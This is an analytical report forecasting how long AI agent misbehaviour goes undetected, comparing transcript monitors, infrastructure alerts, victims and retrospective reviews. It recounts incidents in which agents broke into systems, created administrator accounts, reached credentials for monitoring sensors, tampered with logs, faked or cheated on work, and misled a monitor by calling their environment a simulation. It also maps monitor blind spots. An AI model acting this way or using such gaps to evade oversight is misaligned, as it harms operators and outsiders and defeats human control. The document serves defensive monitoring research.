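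Like OpenAI, Anthropic had concentrated its monitoring on everyday use, especially coding. In April, it reported that its regular monitoring didn't cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or most tests. Separate monitors covered the training, but Anthropic warned that they might miss rare incidents. Developers also switch off many safeguards in tests to see what a model can do, so an agent in a test often had fewer restrictions and less supervision than one helping a customer.

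This gap is closing. OpenAI now aims to monitor every task in which a model can use tools. Anthropic has expanded its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents, and asks outside testers to monitor their runs in real time. These changes should shorten delays for the kind of incident that dominated 2026.

Some monitoring gaps are harder to close because the developer doesn't know about them. One Anthropic employee, whose use of AI wasn't logged, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started several helper agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to rud.is, Anthropic found out only because the jobs had disappeared. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no transcript to check.

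From May 2025 to April 2026, another of Anthropic's safeguards, the filters that block dangerous questions about biology, didn't run on about 133 million exchanges with contractors who rate the models' answers. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. These filters look for misuse by people, not misbehaviour by agents, but a transcript monitor could fail in the same way, since it produces no alerts either when it is switched off or when it finds nothing to flag. Anthropic concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

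One defence is to plant a staged case in the traffic every day and check that it sets off an alert. If it doesn't, staff learn within a day that something is broken, rather than eleven months later.

Companies that only deploy agents probably have far less monitoring than the companies that develop them, and many may have none, though there is no reliable count. Partnership on AI notes that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and questions whether market incentives and regulation will be enough to make companies pay for it. A business that bought an agent to save on staff has little reason to double what it spends on the agent to guard against a problem it has never seen.

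Such a company may depend on the supplier of its agents to monitor them. Salesforce's monitor covers 55,000 organisations, most of which would probably never have built one. It reduces about 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. Salesforce's security team can't read the prompts because they belong to customers, so it judges agents by their activity, such as which records they open and how often. This could reveal an agent that copies a whole database, but is unlikely to reveal one that opens the right records and invents what it reports about them.

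## Which channel is likely to catch an agent first?

A transcript monitor that reads an agent's run as it happens will probably give the first sign of most quiet misbehaviour. Without one, an infrastructure alert is the most likely first sign that an agent is breaking into systems, while falsified work may go unnoticed until someone reviews old transcripts. When the damage is visible, the people who rely on the damaged system will usually notice first.

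This is a judgement about what a working monitor could do. We know of no dated incident from 2026 that a transcript monitor caught as it happened, mainly because few monitors covered the tests in which most of the incidents occurred.

### What each channel can reveal

| Channel | What it can reveal | Earliest likely signal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor | The agent's reasoning and actions | Seconds to hours | Runs it doesn't cover, and harm that the agent explains away |
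| Infrastructure alert | Network scans, odd logins, outages, high bills | Seconds for a scan, weeks for a bill | Anything the agent has permission to do |
| The agent's user | Wrong results, missing files | Minutes after obvious damage | Plausible false results, and side effects elsewhere |
| Victim | Activity on its own systems | Hours to days, if ever | Quiet copying of data |
| Platform in between | Suspicious uploads and accounts | About an hour, in PyPI's case | Activity that looks like an ordinary customer's |
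| Outside researcher | Traces left in public | Days to months | Anything private |
| Retrospective review | Everything in the stored transcripts | Whenever someone starts one | Runs that nobody stored or searched |

A transcript monitor can flag a plan before the agent carries it out. It can also find evidence of misbehavior in the transcripts of agents that did nothing wrong themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes an agent that found the second message board, called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused to join in. That agent's transcript alone would have given a monitor evidence about the others.

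Infrastructure alerts don't depend on how an agent explains itself, but they work only if the activity stands out from normal use. In March 2026, intruders stole a key that METR used to run public AI models. The intruders used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before staff realised that the extra usage wasn't part of a test (METR, 2026). METR often runs very large tests, so its staff were used to heavy usage and meaningless error messages. The model's developer had also provided the credits for free, so METR didn't see a growing bill.

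Those intruders were people, but an agent that spent its operator's credits on unauthorised work would leave a similar trace. A small firm that normally pays $200 a month would be much more likely to notice, though perhaps only when the bill came. METR has since added spending alerts where it can.

The user knows what they asked the agent to do, which a security tool usually doesn't. If someone asks an agent to summarise their inbox and then finds forty new messages in the sent folder, they know at once that something is wrong. But if the agent sent those messages from another account, the user would see only a good summary.

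Victims see the activity but not the task behind it. Anthropic reports that in one of its incidents, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it broke into one. Strangers probe internet-connected systems all the time, so few companies would investigate one more scan. A platform such as PyPI can react faster because it routinely checks uploads, but it may remove a malicious file without trying to find out who made it.

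Outside researchers can find what an organisation's own staff have overlooked. In May, METR learned that hackers were targeting it and took down most of its public services. A few days later it put one back online without noticing a flaw that exposed unpublished data. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. Outside researchers can examine only what is open to the public, which excludes most of what agents do inside a company.

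They could also set traps. The forum post *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* proposes decoy services, such as computing power for sale with no identity checks, that would attract an agent acting on its own. The post has no data on how many agents such decoys would catch, and one commenter worried that future agents might learn about the decoys from the post. Decoys may work better inside a company's network. OpenAI is adding them to its research systems, where no legitimate task should touch them, so any contact deserves attention.

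### The arithmetic of competing channels

Several channels can monitor for the same incident, and the first to detect it determines the delay. This example assumes that each channel has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of detecting the misbehaviour on each day that it remains undetected. It also assumes that the channels are independent, so one channel's failure doesn't change the chance that another will fail. The rates below are invented.

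| Channel | Hazard per day | Chance of coming first |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript monitor | 0.20 | 74% |
| Operator's staff | 0.05 | 19% |
| Victim | 0.02 | 7% |
| **Total** | **0.27** | **100%** |

A channel's chance of coming first is its hazard divided by the total, so the monitor's is 0.20 ÷ 0.27 = 74%. The chance that the misbehaviour is still undetected after *t* days is e^(−0.27*t*). This falls to one half at the median delay, which is

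ln 2 ÷ 0.27 = 0.693 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 2.6 days.

Without the monitor, the total hazard is 0.07 and the median delay rises to 9.9 days. The monitor therefore shortens the median delay by about a week, even though the other channels would eventually find every case.

The result also depends on whether "detection" means the first signal or the point when staff recognize what it means. Suppose the rates above are for first signals, and staff wrongly dismiss half of the monitor's alerts but always understand a signal from the other two channels. The monitor's hazard for recognition is then 0.10, the median time to recognition is 4.1 days, and the monitor accounts for 59% of recognitions instead of 74%. Training staff to take alerts seriously could help as much as doubling the monitor's speed.

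In this model, the delay is the same whichever channel comes first. The median is 2.6 days whether the victim reports the case or the monitor flags it, because the monitor usually flags a case before a slow victim would report it. In Mandiant's data on real intrusions, however, the median was much longer when outsiders reported the intrusion than when victims found it themselves.

### Gaps in coverage lengthen the tail

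A gap in monitoring alone can produce such a difference. Suppose the monitor covers only half of the agents, so that only the operator's staff or the victim can catch the other half. Cases that the monitor catches still have a median of 2.6 days, but those that victims report now have a median of 7.4 days. Victims are no slower to notice than before, but more of the cases they report now involve agents that no monitor was watching.

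The gap has a much larger effect on the slowest cases than on the typical one.

| Share of agents monitored | Median delay, days | 90% caught within | 99% caught within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.6 | 8.5 days | 17 days |
| 90% | 2.8 | 10.5 days | 33 days |
| 50% | 4.7 | 23 days | 56 days |
| None | 9.9 | 33 days | 66 days |

When monitoring coverage falls from 100% to 50%, the median detection time rises by about two days, but the time needed to catch 90% of cases rises by more than two weeks. By day 23, only about one in 500 of the monitored misbehaving agents is still undetected, compared with one in five of the unmonitored ones, so almost all the remaining cases are in the unmonitored half.

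Even if the monitor instantly caught every agent it covered, catching 90% of all cases would still take 23 days. Extending the existing monitor from 50% to 90% of agents would cut that to 10.5 days. An operator that tracks only its median delay could easily choose the wrong improvement, because the median is almost as low with 90% coverage as with full coverage.

The real gap can also be wider than the share of unmonitored runs suggests, because agents in those runs may be more likely to misbehave. The tests that led to the Hugging Face attack ran without OpenAI's monitors or many of its usual safeguards. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions.

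For example, suppose a monitor covers 90% of an operator's runs, but agents misbehave 100 times as often in the other 10%. For every 9 cases of misbehaviour in the monitored runs, there are 100 in the unmonitored ones. The monitor therefore covers only 9 of every 109 cases, or about 8%.

### Channels that share a blind spot

The model assumes that channels fail independently, which is often false. Suppose the monitor and the operator's staff are each unable to detect 20% of cases. If these failures are unrelated, both channels miss 4% of cases, and 90% of all cases are discovered within 15 days. If both channels miss the same cases, only the victim can discover that 20%, and reaching 90% takes 35 days. The median hardly changes, rising from 3.3 days to 3.5. If the misbehaviour has no outside victim, nobody ever discovers the 20% that both channels miss.

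One of Anthropic's incidents shows how two channels can make the same mistake. The Mythos 5 model described its surroundings as a simulation, which misled the company's offline monitor. Anthropic's staff recognised the break-in, but their July report largely accepted the model's explanation. Anthropic later wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. Adding a human reviewer helps less if the reviewer starts from the same misleading account as the monitor.

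Separating the evidence from the agent's account could make the channels more independent. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the system was real. A monitor that reads isolated results could therefore catch some cases that a monitor reading the full transcript would miss, but it would lack the context to recognise a plan spread over many steps.

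An agent can also damage several channels at once. Axios reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. We know of no evidence that they used these credentials to interfere with alerts, but an agent that did so might silence every alert that relied on that tool.

Mandiant recommends an alert for when logs unexpectedly stop arriving, because an intruder may have switched off logging. OpenAI now wants overlapping controls that an agent would have to defeat separately.

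Constant hazards are unrealistic too. Hugging Face later reconstructed 1,135 actions by the agents on 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze, so an alarm had far more to detect on the second day. A transcript monitor's hazard may instead fall over time, because it usually reads each action once, soon after it happens. A case it misses today may have almost no chance of being flagged next week.

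Retrospective reviews mainly limit how long misbehaviour can go unnoticed. In the example with half the agents monitored, suppose the operator also reviews all its transcripts every 90 days and finds everything the other channels missed. If misbehaviour is equally likely to start on any day, the review is the first to catch the agent in only about 10% of cases, but no case lasts longer than 90 days. Real reviews miss some incidents, but they can still make the longest cases much shorter, even if they are rarely the first to catch an agent.

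In 2026, they came first far more often because the other channels had so little chance of finding the quiet incidents. OpenAI's announcement then prompted several organisations to search at about the same time, which is another reason real channels aren't independent.

### The likely first channel for four kinds of misbehaviour

The table ranks the channels for an operator whose transcript monitor covers the run and works continuously. An operator without such a monitor can remove that channel and move the others up.

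| Type of misbehaviour | Likely order of first signals | Most likely source of recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Visible damage | User, infrastructure alert, transcript monitor | User |
| Attack on outsiders | Transcript monitor, infrastructure alert, platform or victim, retrospective review | Operator's staff, sometimes after the victim |
| Misuse of the operator's own systems | Infrastructure alert, transcript monitor, staff who use the system, retrospective review | Security staff who read the transcripts |
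| Falsified work | Transcript monitor, retrospective review, user | Someone who compares the work with an independent record |

The user is likely to notice visible damage first because it interrupts their work. This is how Anthropic learned that an agent had deleted jobs in an unlogged run.

Ransomware is the nearest equivalent among intrusions. In ransomware cases, victims' own staff or tools gave the first evidence almost as often as the attacker did. But ransomware gangs usually spend days preparing, so those tools have time to detect the attack. The tools would have almost no time to detect an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds.

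An outage can set off an alert before any user complains, particularly at night. Either way, people quickly notice that something is broken, but they can take longer to work out why, as they did after OpenAI's July outage.

When an agent attacks outsiders, a monitor is most likely to catch it first because a monitor can flag the agent before it reaches a victim. OpenAI's replay of the July attack supports this, though with the benefit of hindsight. A network alert is the next most likely, as at AISI, but it's less useful when the agent is allowed to use the internet and outside traffic is normal.

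Outsiders rank lower because whether they notice an agent depends heavily on what it does. A platform or victim may react within hours if the agent publishes malware or posts thousands of strange messages, but they may not notice an agent that only reads or copies files, as in the Medicare case. An operator without live monitoring will probably discover that kind of attack in a retrospective review, if at all.

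A victim that notices an attack may still struggle to work out what happened. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material because the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to a model on its own servers and finished the analysis within hours, when it would normally have taken days. It still needed OpenAI's evidence to learn whose agents were responsible.

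Infrastructure alerts are narrowly the most likely channel to catch misuse of the operator's own systems first. Companies have spent years building alarms for odd logins and network scans, and these alarms usually cover agents whose transcripts no monitor reads. Infrastructure alerts gave the first known signal at Alibaba and after OpenAI's agents took over the package store in June.

But they aren't always quick. OpenAI's agents resumed activity against its internal networks on 13 July, six days before the alert that led to the company's full response. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. An alert for each new administrator account might have given an earlier signal.

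This order applies to agents that exceed their permissions. If an operator gives an agent access to payroll and the agent makes false entries, the login is normal, so the transcript monitor ranks first. In both situations, staff will probably need the transcripts to recognize the misbehavior. A network alert can show that an agent is probing other machines, but staff may mistake this for part of its task, as they may have done at OpenAI in June.

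A transcript monitor is likely to catch falsified work first because it can compare what the agent did with what it reported. Automated checks of the result are easier to satisfy. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked throughout the hacking test, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. That effort was unnecessary because the scorer checked only whether the answer was correct, not how the agent had found it.

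In another case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received full credit. OpenAI found this kind of cheating in retrospective reviews, which also showed it had become more common during training. The agents often described their cheating openly in their reasoning, so a monitor would have had a good chance of catching it at the time.

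Users come last because a false result that looks right gives them no reason to complain. But at most companies nobody reviews old transcripts, so users may be the only channel left. The misbehavior then goes unnoticed until someone checks the work against an independent record, which may never happen.

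## What delays should we expect over the next few years?

About half of the agent incidents that begin in 2027 will probably still be unrecognised four months later, and about a third will never be recognised. Among those that are, the median delay should be about 20 days. These numbers are our own judgement, because no record of agent incidents is large or representative enough to calculate them from.

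The forecast covers misbehaviour serious enough that the operator would have stopped the agent if they had known about it. Operators include ordinary companies as well as AI developers. The delay runs from when the misbehaviour starts to when it is recognised.

### A median for each kind of misbehaviour

The range in the table should contain nine out of ten of the incidents that people eventually recognise.

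| Kind | Comparison with people | Evidence from agents | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible damage | None that fits well | One case, probably noticed within hours | 4 hours | 5 minutes to 8 days |
| Attack on outsiders | 14 days, raised to 20 | About 60 days | 20 days | 1 to 400 days |
| Misuse of the operator's systems | 9 and 122 days | 9 and 68 days | 30 days | 1.5 to 600 days |
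| Falsified work | 12 months | No well-dated case | 60 days | 2 days to 5 years |

Where two figures differ, the forecast uses their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For 10 and 1,000 days, that is 100 days, ten times the lower figure and a tenth of the higher. An ordinary average would be 505 days, which mostly reflects the higher figure.

**Visible damage.** If an agent deletes a database on a Tuesday morning, someone will probably complain within minutes, though a deletion late on a Friday may not draw a complaint until Monday. The eight-day upper end allows for systems that people open only once a week. Ransomware is a poor guide to these delays because most of its dwell time is preparation that an agent doesn't need.

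**Attacks on outsiders.** The median of 14 days that Mandiant reports for intrusions leaves out slow cases that nobody has found yet, so 20 days is a better starting point. The dated agent incidents had a median of about two months, which gives

√(20 × 60) ≈ 35 days.

But most of those incidents happened in tests that nobody monitored closely. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). With a working alarm, AISI's delay was three days. These are reasons to lower the estimate to 20 days. The upper end of 400 days reflects the 6% of intrusions in 2025 that lasted more than a year.

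This category includes harm to outsiders that involves no break-in. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed a false murder tip with the Philadelphia police, according to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026).

**Misuse of the operator's systems.** We forecast a delay of 30 days, which lies between two estimates. Organisations that detect an intrusion themselves take a median of 9 days, while North Korean IT workers, who abuse access they already have, go unnoticed for a median of 122. The geometric mean of these is 33 days. OpenAI took 9 days to discover that agents had taken over its package store and 68 to understand what had grown out of their message board, for a geometric mean of 25 days. We have not lowered the forecast to allow for better monitoring, because most operators probably watch their agents less closely than OpenAI does.

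**Falsified work.** Workplace fraud lasts a median of 12 months. In ACFE's data, 56% of frauds came to light within a year and 78% within two. An agent's false work often comes to light sooner, when someone tries to use it, and ten days is a reasonable guess for such cases. Combining the two figures gives

√(365 × 10) ≈ 60 days.

The upper end of five years comes from the fraud data, where 5% of cases lasted longer.

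### Incidents that never come to light

These medians exclude incidents that nobody ever recognises. An estimated 2% of incidents involving visible damage are never recognised, compared with 20% of attacks on outsiders, 30% of incidents involving misuse of the operator's systems and 50% of those involving falsified work.

The best evidence on attacks comes from Anthropic, whose first search missed one of the four incidents it now knows about. That 25% miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on only four cases. Other operators may miss more, since Anthropic had kept its transcripts and was looking for this exact problem. But a victim may complain even if the operator's search fails, so the forecast uses 20%.

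When an agent misuses its operator's own systems, there may be no outside victim to complain, and many companies will delete their logs before they suspect anything. Falsified work has the highest share, at 50%, because so much of it goes unchecked. Nobody has measured how much, so this is the least supported estimate in the forecast.

AI reviewers can also miss misbehavior. Forlini describes an OpenAI agent that bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. The AI model that graded the agent's work didn't consistently flag this, and it marked some of the responses as correct.

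As with intrusions, a forecast of detection delays is too optimistic if it ignores incidents that are never discovered. Suppose ten agents falsify their work, and operators discover five of them after 10, 30, 60, 120 and 300 days but never discover the other five. The median delay for the discovered cases is 60 days, but operators take 300 days to catch even half of the ten agents.

### Putting the four kinds together

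To combine the estimates, we need to know how many incidents of each kind have come to light by a given day. The forecast assumes that delays follow a lognormal distribution, in which taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long. The share recognised by day *t* is then

(1 − *n*) × Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) ÷ *s*),

where *n* is the share that nobody ever recognises, *m* is the median for the rest, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread *s* is the natural logarithm of the upper end of the range divided by the median, divided by 1.645.

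For misuse of the operator's systems, *m* is 30 days and *s* is ln(600/30) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 1.82. After 120 days, operators have recognised 78% of the cases they will ever recognise. Because 30% of all cases are never recognised, the share of all cases recognised within 120 days is 0.70 × 78% ≈ 54%.

The forecast's other input is the mix of incidents. The central forecast assumes that half are falsified work, 30% are misuse of the operator's systems, 15% are visible damage and 5% are attacks on outsiders.

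| Kind | Share of all incidents | Recognised within 120 days | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible damage | 15% | 98% | 14.7% |
| Attack on outsiders | 5% | 67% | 3.3% |
| Misuse of the operator's systems | 30% | 54% | 16.3% |
| Falsified work | 50% | 32% | 15.8% |
| **All** | **100%** | | **50.1%** |

The median delay across all incidents is about 120 days, since about half have been recognised by then. The median for recognised incidents alone is 20 days, so an operator that looked only at its known cases would underestimate the typical delay by a factor of six.

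The assumed mix gives falsified work the largest share because models readily fake results when a task is too hard. The podcast host Robert Wiblin quotes OpenAI's testing, in which GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model. Most real tasks are possible, so the everyday rate should be much lower. But agents do so much work that even a low rate would mean far more false reports than break-ins.

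Other mixes give very different answers, even with the same delays for each kind of misbehaviour:

| Mix of incidents | Never recognised | Median of recognised incidents | Median of all incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 35% | 20 days | 120 days |
| More visible: 40% damage, 30% attacks, 20% misuse, 10% falsified work | 18% | 3 days | 9 days |
| More falsified work: 10% damage, 5% attacks, 20% misuse, 65% falsified work | 40% | 28 days | 240 days |

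The cases that reach the news are probably closer to the more visible mix, so an estimate of the typical delay based on press reports could be nine days when the true figure is several months.

The central forecast also depends heavily on the guess that people never recognise 50% of falsified work. If that share is 25%, the overall median falls to 60 days, and if it is 75%, the median rises to more than two years. Better data on break-ins would do little to narrow that range.

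### If monitoring spreads, or falls behind

In the first scenario, monitoring covers most agents by the end of 2028. The largest developers have already started monitoring, and OpenAI also offers it to companies that build agents on its models. Its developer page, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as when the agent transfers sensitive data. The system can stop a conversation, but according to the page, it can also miss problems and flag legitimate work.

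Suppose this cuts the median delay for the three quieter kinds of misbehaviour to a quarter of the central forecast and halves the share that nobody recognises. The median fell by a similar proportion in the earlier hazard example, from 9.9 days to 2.8, with a monitor covering 90% of agents.

In the second scenario, companies add agents faster than they add monitoring, or agents get better at hiding. Cross reports an IBM study in which only 37% of executives said their governance frameworks were designed to scale with the use of agents. Cross also cites a Salt Security survey in which nearly half of security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. Salt Security sells security products, and some of the suspected actions may not have happened. Still, if many of these professionals have only suspicions, their companies may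 lack the records to check them.

The evidence on AI agents hiding their misbehaviour is mixed. OpenAI found that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their message logs, but none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's public models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic also found that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models' written reasoning, which could teach them to hide it.

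In this scenario, the median delays for the quieter kinds double and the shares that nobody recognises grow by half. The mix of kinds is the same in both scenarios.

| | Central forecast | Monitoring spreads | Monitoring falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised within 30 days | 37% | 62% | 25% |
| Never recognised | 35% | 18% | 53% |
| Median of recognised incidents | 20 days | 6 days | 24 days |
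| Median of all incidents | 120 days | 12 days | None, since most never come to light |

When monitoring falls behind, the median detection time for recognised incidents rises by only four days, even though more than half of all incidents are now never recognised. The median stays low because it leaves out the incidents that are hardest to detect. A company could therefore report a steady detection time for years even as it began to miss most of its agents' misbehaviour.

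Both scenarios could happen at once. Large developers could monitor nearly everything, while small companies could fall behind unless their suppliers turn monitoring on by default.

### Why reported delays could rise while detection improves

Developers are searching their old transcripts, which is good but may make reported delays longer in 2027. By 16 October, OpenAI's public disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Forlini reports that most occurred in May or June and that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet online and made an unauthorised payment from it on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September, 67 to 96 days later.

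Suppose a developer's monitor catches 100 incidents in 2026, with a median delay of 10 days. In 2027, a better monitor catches another 100, with a median delay of 3 days. The developer also reviews its old transcripts and finds 150 missed incidents from 2026, each about 300 days old. These make up most of the 250 incidents it recognises in 2027, so the reported median jumps from 10 days to about 300, even though the developer now catches new incidents faster and has cleared up old ones. The 10-day median for 2026 was the misleading figure, because it left out most of that year's incidents.

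Grouping incidents by the year they began avoids the false alarm. The median for 2026 becomes about 300 days, and the median for 2027 is 3 days so far. The 2027 median will probably rise as later reviews find slower cases, so a fair comparison would count the incidents from each year that were recognised within a fixed time, such as 90 days, once all of them have had that long to surface.

OpenAI's page shows why the fixed time matters. Its most recent incident, in which an AI grader tried to upload fraudulent reports, occurred on 6 October and was public within ten days. The June incidents took much longer to become public, but a list dated 16 October can only include October incidents that were found and disclosed quickly.

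### How this compares with other forecasts

We know of no published forecast of how long agent misbehaviour will go unnoticed. Bova's *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* comes nearest, modelling how far safety testing falls behind AI systems' growing abilities. In its simulations, the usual approach to tracking risks can lead to substantial lags when budgets are tight. These are delays in learning what models can do rather than what a particular agent has done, so their lengths aren't comparable with how long misbehaviour goes unnoticed. The two delays are still connected, because an operator that doesn't know an agent can break into other systems has little reason to check whether it has.

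CyberScoop also reports that OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes, but this target covers only the incidents that its monitors flag. If OpenAI meets the target, many of its incidents will fall near the lower end of the ranges above, but those that the monitors miss could still last for months.

### What reporting laws could add

Better forecasts need data on more incidents with known dates, and new laws in Europe, California and New York could provide some. But their reporting deadlines generally start when a company discovers an incident, so they don't directly shorten dwell time. If an agent starts misbehaving on 1 March and its developer finds out on 1 September, a report on 4 September is prompt under all three laws, even though the misbehaviour went unnoticed for 184 days.

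| Law | Deadline | Dates it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay"; the accompanying code of practice sets 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | The code asks for the incident's start and end |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The date of the incident |
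| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | The date of the incident |

A regulator that receives both an incident's date and a prompt report can estimate the dwell time to within a couple of weeks. This is harder for a long incident, because "the date of the incident" could mean the first unauthorised message or the attack two months later. Regulators could solve this by asking for the dates when the incident started, when the first signal appeared and when someone recognised the incident.

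The laws also cover only some incidents. California's definition focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably exclude most 2026 incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting duty applies once a company has placed a model on the market. But the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only. None of the three laws would cover a small company whose agent invents inspection results.

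Even when companies report, the public may not see the dates, because California's emergency-services office will publish only anonymised summaries. These summaries would be far more useful if they included the distribution of delays.

Incident dates may also come from other sources. The Next Web reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and that Hugging Face's chief executive wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their agents did. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but logging an incident only requires recording a few dates.

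### Four questions to score at the end of 2027

These questions are narrower than the full forecast, which can't be scored because nobody will know how many incidents remained hidden. They concern OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and will be scored only on what those companies or a government publish by 31 December 2027.

| Question | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| Among incidents that begin in 2027 and have published dates for both start and recognition, is the median delay under 30 days? | 80% |
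| Does a company describe an incident from 2027 in which a transcript monitor gave the first signal while the agent was still running? | 85% |
| Does a company disclose an incident, recognised in 2027, that had gone unrecognised for more than 365 days? | 65% |
| Does a company publish a trial with at least 50 staged incidents hidden in live traffic, and report that staff failed to recognise at least 10% of them within 30 days? | 20% |

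The start is the date of the agent's first action outside what its operator allowed. Recognition is the date when staff understood, according to the published account, that the agent had taken such an action. An automatic alert that nobody understood doesn't count as recognition. If an account gives only a month, the date is the 15th of that month. The first question is void if fewer than ten incidents have both dates.

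The 80% on the first question is higher than the central forecast alone would justify, because an incident that begins in 2027 can't appear in the count with a delay of more than a year, and one that begins in December must have a delay of less than a month. The third question is biased toward longer delays, because developers are still reviewing transcripts from 2026 and earlier. The figure for the fourth is low mainly because it is doubtful that any company will publish such a trial.

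The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so these forecasts are useful only if their average score is below 0.25.
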